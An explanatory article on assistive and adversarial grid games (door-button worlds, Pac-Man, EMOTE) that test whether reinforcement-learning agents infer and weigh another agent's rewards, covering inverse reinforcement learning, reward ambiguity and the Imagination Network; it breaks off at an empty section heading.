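# Assistive and adversarial games as tests of whether agents model the welfare of other agents

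## What it means to test whether an agent models another's welfare

Assistive and adversarial games are small simulated worlds in which researchers train one software agent alongside another and record how it treats the other. In one such game, two agents move around a grid, each collecting pellets of its own colour. One agent is locked behind a door, and the other passes a button that opens it. Pressing the button carries a small penalty and brings the free agent no benefit, since it can collect all its own pellets and win with the door shut. The researchers want to know whether it presses the button anyway.

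*EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2023) describes this game. The learning agent is the one being trained and tested. The independent agent is behind the door and follows a fixed policy. The learning agent can see the independent agent's actions but not its rewards.

The idea of pairing a game about helping with a game about harming goes back a little further, to *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues from Deakin University in Australia presented at the multi-agent systems conference AAMAS in 2022. Their assistive game was an earlier version of the door. Their adversarial game was Pac-Man, where a ghost hunts the learning agent, which can swallow a power pellet and then earn points by harming the ghost. Senadeera's doctoral abstract from the same conference, *Empathetic Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), describes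 the motivation as building robots that can do their jobs around people while being considerate of those people's existing habits and values. The independent agent does no learning because it stands in for the person. The 2023 preprint moved both games onto the same kind of grid and changed how the learning agent models its neighbour, and Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues published a revised *EMOTE* at the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI in 2024. "Sympathy" and "empathy" in these titles name two ways of computing and don't imply that the program feels anything. In Senadeera's usage, sympathy identifies the other's goals, and empathy also maps them back onto one's own.

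### The terms

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step the agent is in some state s (roughly, what stands where on the grid), takes an action a, and receives a reward R(s, a), a number that the designers attach to events such as eating a pellet. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later: with γ = 0.9, a pellet worth 10 points counts for 9 if it is one step off and for 8.1 if it is two. The agent's action-value function, Q, estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. It satisfies

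Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the state that follows and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. An agent that has learned Q takes whichever action scores highest. Nothing in the formula refers to anybody else's rewards. To an agent trained this way on its own reward alone (the selfish baseline in these experiments), a prisoner behind a door is part of the scenery, and matters only in so far as it gets between the agent and its pellets.

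Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works in reverse, inferring a reward function from observed behaviour on the assumption that the behaviour is at least roughly optimal. Many reward functions would usually explain the same behaviour, though there are methods for narrowing the choice. Senadeera and colleagues give the simple example of an agent that walks from A to B, either because B attracts it or because A repels it. The learning agent in the door game faces this problem when it tries to infer the independent agent's goal, and so does a researcher who tries to infer the learning agent's goal.

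### Whose values count

In these games, an agent's welfare is how well things go for it by its own reward function. An earlier approach by Bussmann and colleagues, which Senadeera and colleagues discuss, instead followed the golden rule. The learning agent valued the other agent's situation as it would if it were in that situation itself. This works when both agents have the same preferences, but an agent that collects red pellets would leave red pellets for an agent that collects yellow ones.

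A reward function is a thin notion of welfare. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), a study of how language models treat one another, distinguishes theories on which welfare consists in good and bad experiences from theories on which it consists in getting what one prefers. A reward function resembles the second sort, and the games don't require a view on whether the agent is a subject that can benefit. The notion is even thinner for the Pac-Man ghost, because its designers gave it only a habit of chasing Pac-Man with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise moving at random. IRL will find rewards that explain this habit, but it is not obvious that the ghost has a true reward function to check them against.

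### Representation, weight and behaviour

The claim that an agent "models another's welfare" can mean three things. It can mean that the agent represents the other's rewards, in that it estimates what the other gains or loses from an event. It can mean that the agent gives this estimate weight in its choices, in which case it matters whether the weight is positive or negative as well as how large it is. Or it can mean only that the agent behaves as a considerate agent would. An agent can fit one of these meanings without fitting all three, and much confusion about the results comes from treating them as the same.

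Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, put the distinction between representation and weight into one line. They were modelling how people watching shapes move around a maze come to see one shape as helping or obstructing another. In their model a social agent j, dealing with an agent i, has the reward function

R_j = ρ · E[R_i] − c,

where E[R_i] is the reward that j expects i to get, c is the cost of j's own action, and ρ is the weight. If ρ is positive j helps, and if ρ is negative j hinders. The expectation comes from j's model of what i is trying to do, and the hinderer needs that model just as much as the helper does. Blocking someone's way takes some idea of where they are going.

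Formal models also separate an agent's estimate of another's reward from the weight it gives that reward. *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs* (2021) uses *Social MDPs*, decision problems in which an agent's reward includes an estimate of another's. An agent that gives this estimate a weight of zero ignores the other, one that gives it a large positive weight helps, and one that gives it a large negative weight stops the other from succeeding. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use a scale on which 1 means valuing others' welfare equally with one's own, 0 means ignoring it, and −1 means valuing harm to others as much as one's own good. An accurate representation of another's rewards is therefore not evidence of goodwill by itself. Senadeera and colleagues train their learning agent on a mixture of its own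 reward and the other's inferred reward, with shares that run from 0 to 1. Their agent can be indifferent but never spiteful because the formula allows no negative weights, though a saboteur could use the same inferred rewards equally well.

### Why behaviour does not settle the matter

In an illustrative version of the button example, the learning agent loses 1 point for pressing the button. It estimates that the open door is worth g points to the prisoner and gives those points a weight w, so it presses if w · g is greater than 1. An agent with g = 10 and w = 0.2 presses. So does an agent with g = 2 and w = 1, which cares five times as much about the prisoner's points but thinks the open door is worth a fifth as many. Increasing the penalty until the agent stops pressing would measure w · g quite precisely, but not w or g separately.

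Walking past the door is no easier to interpret. The agent may know exactly what the door is worth to the other agent but give that agent's welfare no weight. It may give the other's welfare full weight but wrongly infer that the door is worth only half a point to them. Or it may give the other's welfare negative weight and prefer the door shut.

An agent may also press the button without a model of any other agent, perhaps because the button lies on the way to a pellet. In one layout of the door game in Senadeera and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the selfish baseline opened the door in slightly under half of the episodes.

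To study how people infer an agent's goals, Ullman and colleagues showed 20 adults short videos of a large agent and a small one in a maze with two possible goals, a flower and a tree. They stopped the videos at several points and asked what the large agent was trying to do. In one video, the large agent passes over both objects, and at first it could be pursuing either of them or a goal that involves the small agent. Hindering becomes the better explanation only when the large agent turns and blocks the small agent's path. Helping is no easier to recognize by sight, because an agent can help by pushing another along, clearing a boulder or getting out of the way, and these actions are alike in their relation to the other agent's goal.

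More varied evidence can narrow down the motives behind an agent's behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis note that the same behaviour could come from a wish to help, harm or manipulate, and ask when these motives can be distinguished mathematically. Observing agents in a single fixed group leaves their rewards ambiguous, even when their levels of altruism are known. If each agent appears in two groups that play differently enough, its own rewards can be recovered up to an added constant, and not knowing the altruism levels in advance makes this no harder. Intuitively, an explanation that fits an agent's behaviour in one group may fail in another. The proofs assume that agents know one another's rewards and play a kind of equilibrium, which is not true of the door game. Still, they suggest that a test would need to observe a learning agent with more than one partner.

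The gap between behavior and motive is wider with language models. Cassel and colleagues define welfare regard as a disposition to consider, for another's own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm them, but their tests measure only *apparent* welfare regard. A model that gives up computing time to another agent might do so as a means to some larger goal. One that writes protections for the subject into an experiment might do so because of a general aversion to anything that looks like harm.

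Senadeera and colleagues do not have to guess the representation and the weight from behaviour, because they built the learning agent. It contains a separate estimate of the other's rewards and an explicit number for how selfish to be, and they can inspect both. But the agent's training reward included its neighbour's inferred reward, so the games cannot test whether it would come to consider its neighbour unprompted. It is still an open question whether the inference is good enough and the weighting sensible enough to produce considerate behaviour without severely harming the agent's performance on its own task.

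### Why there are two settings

In the assistive game, a considerate agent has to do something it has no reason of its own to do, and in the adversarial game it has to refrain from something it is rewarded for doing. An agent can pass either test for reasons that wouldn't help it pass the other. An agent that keeps its distance from everyone will never harm the ghost, but it will never open a door either. An agent with a habit of pressing buttons will free the prisoner, but we can't infer from that habit how it will treat an enemy it can harm for points.

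The two games also require different inferences. To help in the assistive game, the learning agent has to detect something the other agent gains, such as access to pellets, while holding back in the adversarial game requires detecting something the other loses by being harmed.

The adversarial game is harder than the door game because the other agent is dangerous. On any reasonable reading of its behaviour, the ghost does well when it catches Pac-Man, so a learning agent that always put the ghost's rewards first would have a reason to let itself be caught. Senadeera and colleagues wanted an agent that looks after itself in some situations and gives way in others, and a setting with only doors could not have shown whether they had one. They assume that some policy lets the agent complete its own task while helping or sparing the other at some loss of reward, so the games do not require the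 agent to give up winning.

The two games together poorly distinguish indifference from ill will. An indifferent agent and a spiteful one both leave the door shut, and both have a reason to harm the other agent when doing so benefits them. A case where harming the other would put the agent itself at a disadvantage would help separate them, but neither game includes one.

### Assistive games and assistance games

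Assistive games are different from *assistance games*, despite the similar name. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues defined a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), Fern and colleagues had introduced such games earlier as "hidden-goal" problems. If the person wants coffee, the robot in an assistance game does well when the person gets it. A robot that instead watched the person, inferred a reward for coffee and adopted it as its own would get coffee for itself.

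This fixes how much weight the robot gives the person's welfare before play begins. The robot has no pellets of its own to collect, and it can never gain at the person's expense. It still has to understand what the person wants and coordinate with them, which is difficult. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version with many rounds, in which the person's preference can change from round to round and the assistant sees only the person's actions and the resulting rewards. The paper gives efficient methods that in the long run secure at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

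The other player also differs, because the person in an assistance game has a reason to make themselves understood. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example in which a person makes two items, any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. Working alone, the person should make two paperclips, for 1.02 points. But a robot that takes this to mean the person generally prefers paperclips will make 90 of them, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02 points but have a fair chance of showing the robot that they value both almost equally. The independent agent in the door game, by contrast, follows a fixed policy whether or not anyone is trying to learn from it.

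## The rules, features and rewards of the two kinds of game

In all of these games the agents share a grid and take turns, so that one stands still while the other moves. The designers draw up a short list of events that can carry a reward, called reward features, and give each one a number of points. In each round, which consists of the learning agent's move and the independent agent's reply, a feature has the value 1 if its event happened and 0 if it did not. The learning agent's reward for the round is

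R = r₁f₁ + r₂f₂ + … + rₙfₙ,

where f₁ to fₙ are the features and r₁ to rₙ are their points. For their 2022 games, Senadeera and colleagues assumed that the independent agent's rewards depend on the same features but with different points, which the learning agent has to infer. The choice of features therefore limits what the learning agent can find out. If the list had no entry for the door or for the other agent's pellets, the learning agent could infer nothing about why an open door might matter to its neighbour.

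### Doors that only one agent can open

The 2022 assistive games, Gridworld 1 and Gridworld 2, are adapted from Minigrid, a set of simple grid environments for reinforcement learning. The learning agent gains 10 points for each red pellet it eats and loses 1 point per move. When it eats its last red pellet, it gains 5 more points and the game ends. The independent agent goes after yellow pellets but acts at random a fifth of the time. Only the learning agent can open the door. It loses 1 point for doing so, and the door then stays open with no further penalty. The game also ends if the two agents have made 1,000 moves between them.

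Each agent observes a 5-by-5 patch of the grid around itself. The state also includes both agents' positions and whether the door is open, so the learning agent can detect that the door is shut even when the door is outside its patch.

In Gridworld 1, the independent agent starts behind the door and cannot reach any of its pellets until the learning agent lets it out. In Gridworld 2, it can reach all but one of its pellets without the door being opened. Senadeera and colleagues chose the two layouts to vary how soon the independent agent benefits from an open door. In Gridworld 1 it is better off at once, since every route to its pellets leads through the door. In Gridworld 2 it may be anywhere on the grid when the door opens, and it gains nothing until it reaches the extra pellet. With a discount factor of 0.9, a 10-point pellet 20 steps away is worth about 1.2 points to the agent when the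 door opens.

In Gridworld 1 the door feature is 1 only in the round when the door opens, while in Gridworld 2 it stays at 1 for as long as the door is open. So if the learning agent infers that its neighbour gains or loses something from the door, it counts that amount once in Gridworld 1 but in every round the door is open in Gridworld 2, where even a small error in the amount can add up.

The other features in both Gridworlds are the independent agent eating a pellet, the learning agent eating a pellet, the independent agent winning, and taking a step. The list does not include the learning agent winning, although the learning agent earns 5 points for a win.

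In a hypothetical layout with three red pellets, the learning agent can clear the pellets in 20 ordinary moves. It earns 30 points for the pellets and 5 for winning, and loses 20 for the moves, which leaves 15. If it helps by opening the door, and this takes it four moves out of its way, it finishes with 10. It loses four of those five points for the extra moves and one for opening the door.

For the EMOTE versions, Assistive 1 and Assistive 2, Senadeera and colleagues kept the same two arrangements of door and pellets but added a green button on the floor in front of the door. The learning agent opens the door by stepping on the button. The pellets appear in random places in each episode, so the button is sometimes on the learning agent's route and sometimes far from it.

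The penalty for stepping on the button is 1 point, as it was for the door. The step penalty is also 1 point, but it applies only "in the absence of other rewards". Read literally, this means the button penalty replaces the step penalty, so an agent loses no more by stepping on the button than on any other empty square. An agent would then lose points by helping only if it had to take a detour, and a selfish agent whose shortest route crossed the button would have no reason to walk around it. If the two penalties add up instead, the selfish agent has a weak reason to avoid the button.

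In both the 2022 and 2023 versions, the game ends as soon as the learning agent has all its pellets, even if the independent agent has not had time to collect any. Opening the door just before eating its last pellet therefore does not help the other agent. To help, the learning agent has to open the door early or delay its own win and lose 1 point for each move it waits. Counting how often the door opens does not distinguish useful help from help that comes too late.

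### Games in which the agents can harm each other

The 2022 adversarial game adapts the Berkeley Pac-Man project. It has one ghost and mazes in three sizes, which Senadeera and colleagues call Tiny, Small Classic and Medium Classic. Pac-Man, the learning agent, has to eat all the small white pellets. It earns 10 points for each pellet and 100 for clearing the maze, and it loses 1 point for each step that brings no other reward. The ghost catches Pac-Man when both are on the same square. Pac-Man then loses 500 points and the episode ends.

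Eating one of the larger power pellets reverses the danger for a limited time, so that Pac-Man can harm the ghost. Doing so earns Pac-Man 50 points and sends the ghost back to its starting point. The two larger mazes each contain two power pellets. Pac-Man sees a 7-by-7 patch centred on itself, and the state also includes both agents' positions and whether a power pellet is active. The reward features are eating a pellet, harming the ghost, being killed, winning and taking a step.

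These features all describe events from Pac-Man's side, so the ghost's interests have to be expressed in the same terms. A ghost that wants to catch Pac-Man would gain points for "killed", and one that dislikes being attacked would lose points for "harm".

Besides earning the 50 points, harming the ghost makes Pac-Man safer for a while, because it sends the ghost back to its starting point, which is usually further away. An agent that attacks may therefore be protecting itself as well as collecting a bonus. The ghost's policy, as described, also has no exception for when a power pellet is active. If the ghost keeps chasing Pac-Man during that time, Pac-Man can harm it without hunting it, and has to keep running away to spare it.

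In EMOTE's adversarial games, the learning agent again collects pellets, and a button serves as the power pellet. At the start, only the independent agent can harm the other. When the learning agent steps on the button, the roles reverse for a limited time. The learning agent earns 10 points for harming the independent agent, 20 for each pellet it collects, and 30 for collecting them all. If the independent agent harms it, it loses 50 points and the episode ends. In Adversarial 1, the independent agent has its own pellets to collect. In Adversarial 2, it has none and only tries to harm the learning agent.

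Harm occurs when the agent that can do harm comes within one square of the other, whereas in Pac-Man the two must meet on the same square. Senadeera and colleagues describe no separate attack action, so a learning agent that has pressed the button and then passes close to the other agent on the way to a pellet would harm it without having pursued it. An agent has to take some care over where it walks to spare the other, and some of the harm that the experimenters count is probably careless.

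A separate number, the button status, shows which agent can currently do harm. It is 0 when the independent agent is dangerous and 1 when the learning agent is. The grid does not include this information, so two moments in a game can look identical on the grid but call for opposite behaviour. When the independent agent is two squares away, for example, the learning agent should retreat if the status is 0 but approach if it is 1, because it could then earn 10 points.

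The status also complicates the learning agent's model of the independent agent. At status 1 the independent agent tries to get away, as the learning agent would at status 0, so a model based on the learning agent's own experience has to swap 0 and 1. EMOTE includes a network that converts the independent agent's situation into one in which the learning agent would act the same way. Senadeera and colleagues found that when the true status was 0, the converted status averaged between 0.76 and 0.88, depending on the game and the version of the network. When the true status was 1, it averaged between 0.12 and 0.24. The network had approximately learned the reversal, although in one version the values for Adversarial 2 varied widely around their average.

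### A game about taking the other's pellets

In the 2024 version of *EMOTE*, Senadeera and colleagues add a game in which the learning agent shares a grid with two independent agents, each with pellets of its own. The learning agent can pick up pellets of any colour but earns points only for its own. Each pellet it takes from the others leaves them with one fewer. This game is neither assistive nor adversarial in the sense used so far.

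The learning agent gets no reward for taking the others' pellets, but it takes them when they are in its way because walking over them is quicker than walking around them. The harm is a side effect, and a considerate agent can avoid it by taking a few extra steps. This is similar to the effort of opening a door, but here the agent has to refrain from a harmful action, as it does in the adversarial games.

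### The rewards side by side

The table gives the learning agent's rewards in the two-agent games. For the EMOTE games it uses the figures in the 2023 preprint.

| Event | Gridworld 1 and 2 | Assistive 1 and 2 | Pac-Man | Adversarial 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating one of its own pellets | +10 | +10 | +10 | +20 |
| Collecting them all (win) | +5 | +5 | +100 | +30 |
| Taking a step | −1 | −1 | −1 | not given in the text |
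| Opening the door | −1 | −1 | no door | no door |
| Harming the other agent | not possible | not possible | +50 | +10 |
| Being harmed | not possible | not possible | −500 | −50 |
| Lowest to highest reward | −1 to +10 | −1 to +10 | −500 to +100 | −50 to +30 |

In the 2024 version, Senadeera and colleagues write that they set the learning agent's rewards to be the same across the assistive and adversarial games, to show that EMOTE infers consistent rewards when the layout changes. But in the preprint, a pellet is worth 10 points and a win 5 in the assistive games, while a pellet is worth 20 and a win 30 in the adversarial ones.

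The rewards may have changed between the two versions, but this seems unlikely. For the form of EMOTE that redraws the whole picture at once, both papers report the same door-opening, harm and win rates in all four games, down to the margins of error. Such a match would be unlikely if the learning agent had trained on different rewards. The statement may mean only that the two assistive games share one set of rewards and the two adversarial games share another. This would fit its stated purpose, since the layout is what changes within each pair. The text of the 2024 version gives only one of the values, 10 points for a pellet in the assistive games, so the question remains unresolved.

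The value range, from the lowest reward to the highest, is far wider in the adversarial games. It spans 11 points in the assistive games, 80 in EMOTE's adversarial games and 600 in Pac-Man. Small penalties can also add up. An agent that wandered around Gridworld 1 until time ran out would make about 500 moves and lose about 500 points, as much as Pac-Man loses by dying. But discounting shrinks the later penalties. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless series of 1-point penalties is worth only −10 at the start, while dying on the next move is worth nearly −500 to Pac-Man. The width of the range also affects how well the learning agent can put its neighbour's inferred rewards on the same scale as its own.

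A selfish agent has a slight reason not to open the door, but a strong reason to attack in Pac-Man. Harming the ghost once is worth as much as five pellets. In the two larger mazes, an agent that takes both chances to attack earns 100 points from harm, the same as it gets for winning. In EMOTE's adversarial games, harming the other agent is worth only half a pellet. An agent gives up much less by holding back there, so a low harm rate is weaker evidence of restraint.

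The risk of dying further reduces a selfish agent's incentive to attack. Pac-Man's penalty for dying is ten times its bonus for harm, so an attack that raises the chance of dying by more than 10 percentage points lowers even a selfish agent's expected reward. In the EMOTE games the penalty is five times the bonus, so the threshold is 20 percentage points. Both thresholds are lower in practice, because an agent that dies also loses the chance to eat the remaining pellets and earn the bonus for winning. A selfish agent would therefore also avoid some of the attacks that the learning agent passes up.

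### Winning without doing harm

The adversarial games are not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so the learning agent could spare its opponent only by giving up as much as the opponent gained. The difference is clearest in Adversarial 1, where each agent has its own pellets and both can collect plenty of them in the same episode without harming each other.

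Pac-Man and Adversarial 2 come closer to pure conflict, because the independent agent only hunts. A capture benefits the hunter and badly hurts the learning agent. But the learning agent earns most of its points from pellets and from winning, neither of which requires harming the hunter. If it clears the grid and leaves the hunter alone, it gives up only the bonus for harm. The hunter then catches nothing, but it is still better off than if the learning agent had won and also attacked it.

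This allows for the considerate policy that Senadeera and colleagues assume exists, and the loss of reward from following it can be quite small. The game doesn't require an agent to use the power pellets or the button, so it could leave them alone for the whole episode. It could also use them only for protection and keep its distance from the other agent until the effect wears off. Neither approach harms the other agent, though an agent that never presses the button has to collect all its pellets while the other agent is dangerous to it.

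The two agents have unequal power over each other in both kinds of game. In the assistive games, the independent agent needs the learning agent to open the door. The learning agent needs nothing from the independent agent and has nothing to fear from it, so it has no prospect of a returned favour. In the adversarial games, each agent can harm the other, but only the learning agent can reverse the danger, by eating a power pellet or stepping on a button. The independent agent can only keep away. The learning agent has a selfish reason to keep its distance while the independent agent is dangerous, but not once the danger has reversed.

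### How alike the two agents are

EMOTE relies on similarities between the agents, and Senadeera and colleagues rated their four games by how much similarity each offers. They call a feature analogous if, with some other feature in its place, the learning agent would behave as the independent agent does. For example, if the independent agent heads for a yellow pellet and the learning agent would head for a red pellet in the same place, the agents' pellets are analogous. The degree of analogy is the fraction of a game's features that are analogous.

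The ratings are given in words, and the fraction is not calculated. Adversarial 1 has a high degree of analogy because both agents collect pellets, try to harm each other and try to avoid harm. The assistive games have a moderate degree because the agents treat their pellets alike but only one can open the door. Adversarial 2 has a lower degree because the agents have only the ability to harm each other in common. The 2022 games came before these ratings, but by the same standard Pac-Man would resemble Adversarial 2, because its ghost collects nothing.

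This fraction counts every feature equally, so a game with a low rating is not necessarily a poor test. In Adversarial 2 the agents share only their vulnerability to harm, but that is what the learning agent most needs to understand. It loses 50 points when it is harmed, and can use that experience to estimate what its neighbour would lose. The assistive games have a higher rating, but the agents differ at the button, where the learning agent has to decide whether to help. The independent agent never presses a button, so the learning agent has to work out the open door's value to the independent agent from the pellets on the other side.

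In the 2024 version, Senadeera and colleagues dropped the ratings and described where they expect the approach to fail. If the independent agent has more varied goals than the learning agent, the learning agent will model it crudely, because it has no experience that corresponds to some of those goals. They also expect trouble when the agents' goals have little in common, for example when one collects items and the other explores. Adversarial 2 comes close to that case, since one agent gathers pellets and the other hunts the first.

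## How the learning agent infers what the other agent values

In the 2022 games, the learning agent estimates the independent agent's rewards with cascaded supervised inverse reinforcement learning (CSI). EMOTE keeps the last step of CSI but replaces the model of the other agent that comes before it. Both methods use a record of the independent agent's actions to estimate how many points it gets for each event. The record alone doesn't determine those numbers, so each method adds its own assumptions.

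### Cascaded supervised IRL

*A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning* (Klein, Piot and colleagues, 2013) splits IRL into two standard machine-learning tasks. In this method, called CSI, a classifier learns to predict which action the observed agent takes in each state, and a regression then fits rewards to the classifier's output. Some other IRL methods guess a reward function, work out the best policy for it, compare that policy with the observed behaviour, and repeat with a better guess. CSI does not need to work out a best policy to infer rewards, which makes it practical for an agent that is still learning to play.

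Many classifiers score every possible action and predict the one with the highest score, much as an agent that has learned Q takes the action with the highest Q-value. *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* explains that CSI relies on this resemblance and treats the classifier's scores as if they were the observed agent's Q-values.

In the version that Senadeera and colleagues used in 2022, a neural network takes the state s in which the independent agent is about to move and gives each action a score, Q̂(s, a). (The hat marks an estimate.) A softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

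P(a | s) = exp(Q̂(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q̂(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. Training adjusts the network so that the moves the independent agent really made become more probable. After enough examples, the network should predict that an agent next to a yellow pellet will step onto it.

The next step rearranges the Bellman equation, the formula for Q given earlier, so that the reward now is Q minus the discounted value of what follows:

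R̂(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − γ · max Q̂(s′, a′).

Here s′ is the next state in which the independent agent moves. The learning agent moves in between, so an event it causes, such as the door opening, can count towards the independent agent's reward for that round.

This gives one number for each observed move, and the regression finds the points per feature that best fit these numbers. If the number is −1 when the independent agent only takes a step and 9 when it also eats a yellow pellet, the regression assigns −1 to the step and 10 to the pellet. Senadeera and colleagues run the regression on a separate store that admits only transitions the learning agent has not seen before, which keeps thousands of ordinary steps from outweighing the few rounds in which something else happens.

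Klein and colleagues showed that the observed policy is close to optimal for the rewards that CSI computes. The rewards therefore explain the behaviour, but they may not be the agent's own.

### Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives several reasons why behaviour does not uniquely determine an agent's rewards. A reward function that gives everything the same reward makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by ten doesn't change what it does. The same behaviour can also be optimal under two quite different sets of rewards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that collecting more data does not always help, because several reward functions can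 fit equally well even with unlimited data.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) describes a further ambiguity, which comes from the softmax step. Adding the same amount to every score in a state leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. If an agent goes left 88 per cent of the time and right otherwise, scores of 2 for left and 0 for right predict this, and so do scores of 7 and 5. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the best score in the state to the left is 1. With scores of 2 and 0, the inferred reward for going left is 2 − 0.9, or 1.1 points. With scores of 7 and 5, it is 6.1. If the extra 5 points are instead added to every score in the state to the left, it is −3.4. The predicted behaviour is the same in all three cases, so the classifier's accuracy is no basis for choosing among these rewards.

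Van der Laan and colleagues work out an extreme case in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the agent takes it, and future rewards count for nothing. These rewards explain the behaviour perfectly, but they imply that the agent goes left because it likes going left from there, and that the pellet it is heading for is irrelevant. Selecting a single set of rewards requires a convention, called a normalisation, such as giving one particular action a reward of zero or making the rewards in each state average to zero. The researchers' own method also begins with a classifier, but it builds the normalisation into the regressions that follow.

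Senadeera and colleagues describe no such convention for the scores in the 2022 games. The regression partly makes up for this, because it gives a yellow pellet the same value wherever the agent finds it. But if all the scores shift by the same constant, every inferred reward shifts by a tenth of that constant when γ is 0.9. The regression will then probably attribute most of the change to the value of taking a step, since that feature is active in nearly every round.

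An ambiguous reward function is not always a problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that any reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one is enough for computing an optimal policy. Van der Laan's "logarithm" rewards can also be used to compare how well two policies would do from the same starting state.

A considerate learning agent needs more than this, because it has to compare what an open door is worth to the independent agent with the points it would itself lose. A tenfold error in the scale of the inferred rewards therefore matters, and Senadeera and colleagues rescale them for this reason. The learning agent also has to compare states in which the door is shut with states in which it is open, and adding an arbitrary amount to every score in the open-door states can reverse that comparison. The learning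 agent can't correct this error by watching the independent agent, which chooses where to walk but not whether the door is open.

In the 2022 games, the inferred reward for the door was strongly positive in Gridworld 1 and slightly negative in Gridworld 2, although an open door helps the independent agent in both. Senadeera and colleagues attribute this difference to the longer delay before the agent benefits in Gridworld 2, but arbitrary differences between the scores for open-door and shut-door states could also explain it.

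The softmax also assumes that an agent makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. But the independent agent in the Gridworlds acts at random a fifth of the time, whatever the stakes. If it has four possible moves and one is best, it makes the best move 85 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent. A classifier that fits this exactly scores the best move about 2.8 higher than each of the others (the natural logarithm of 85/5), whether the pellet ahead is worth 1 point or 100, so the difference in scores carries no information about how much the agent cares about the pellet.

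This is a general problem. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result that it is generally impossible to infer both an agent's rewards and how it chooses actions from its behaviour, and Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong assumption about how it chooses almost always produces wrong rewards. The softmax assumption still leads to the right optimal policies for agents that take their best action most often, as this one does, but the learning agent also needs to know the sizes of the rewards.

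### EMOTE's Imagination Network

In EMOTE, the learning agent doesn't learn a new set of scores for its neighbour but uses its own. It learns an action-value function, Q_learn, from the points it receives in play. To model the independent agent, it takes the state that agent is in, s_i, and passes it through a neural network called the Imagination Network, which outputs an altered version, the empathetic state s_e. It then applies a copy of Q_learn to the altered state and treats the results as the independent agent's values:

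Q̂_indep(s_i, a) ≈ Q_learn(s_e, a).

The rearranged Bellman equation turns these values into rewards, as in CSI. Senadeera and colleagues compare the process to how a person who loves chocolate but dislikes liquorice understands someone else's enjoyment of liquorice by imagining that they are eating chocolate.

The empathetic state has to meet one condition: the learning agent's highest-valued action in s_e must be the action a_i that the independent agent took in s_i. Many altered states would meet it. To choose among them, the Imagination Network trains on a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

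Loss = (1 − δ) · CE(a_i, π_learn(s_e)) + δ · ‖s_i − s_e‖₁.

The cross-entropy term, CE, uses π_learn, the softmax of Q_learn, which gives the probability of each action under the learning agent's own values. CE is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of a_i, the independent agent's move. It is close to 0 when the learning agent would almost certainly have made the same move, and grows as that becomes less likely. The distance term adds up the differences between the original and altered states, and is 0 if the network changes nothing. Together, the two terms favour the smallest change that makes the learning agent likely to choose the independent agent's move.

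The number δ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. With δ at 0, the network could output something uninterpretable as long as it led to the right action. With δ at 1, it copies the original state, so the learning agent attributes its own values to the other agent unchanged. Senadeera and colleagues found that high values of δ worked well because they preserve walls and floors, which both agents treat alike. In the three-agent game, they kept δ at 1 until the network could copy states accurately, then let it make changes. They note in the preprint that training can still be unstable because the two terms cannot both reach 0.

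Training on this loss changes only the Imagination Network. Q_learn learns separately from the game's rewards, and EMOTE refreshes its copy of Q_learn every few episodes. The learning agent needs a separate Imagination Network for each agent it models. It also needs access to the independent agent's observations of the state, which Senadeera and colleagues compare to robots sharing their sensor readings. A robot working around people would have to estimate what they see.

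### Swapping the pellets

In the preprint's example, Agent 1 wants green pellets and Agent 2 wants red ones. Agent 2 has a red pellet to its left and a green pellet below it, and it moves left. In the same position, Agent 1 would move down. If the Imagination Network swaps the two pellets, Agent 1 would move left too, towards what is now a green pellet. The value Agent 1 gives this move becomes its estimate of what moving left is worth to Agent 2.

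An example with made-up numbers shows how the loss can produce the swap. Suppose that left and down are the only moves, that Agent 2 moved left, and that Agent 1 values moving towards a green pellet at 9 points and moving the other way at 7.3. In the original state, Agent 1 would move left with a probability of about 0.15, so the cross-entropy for Agent 2's move is about 1.87. After the swap, the probability rises to about 0.85 and the cross-entropy falls to about 0.17.

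The swap therefore reduces the cross-entropy by 1.7 but increases the distance by changing two squares. If each changed square adds 1 to the distance, the swap lowers the total loss only when δ is below about 0.46. If the distance is instead averaged over the 25 squares that the agent can see, the swap lowers the loss for any δ up to about 0.95, so the network can still make changes when δ is high. Above the threshold in either case, the network would leave the pellets as they are, and Agent 1 would continue to model Agent 2 as an agent that wants green pellets and keeps walking the wrong way.

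### What the empathetic states showed

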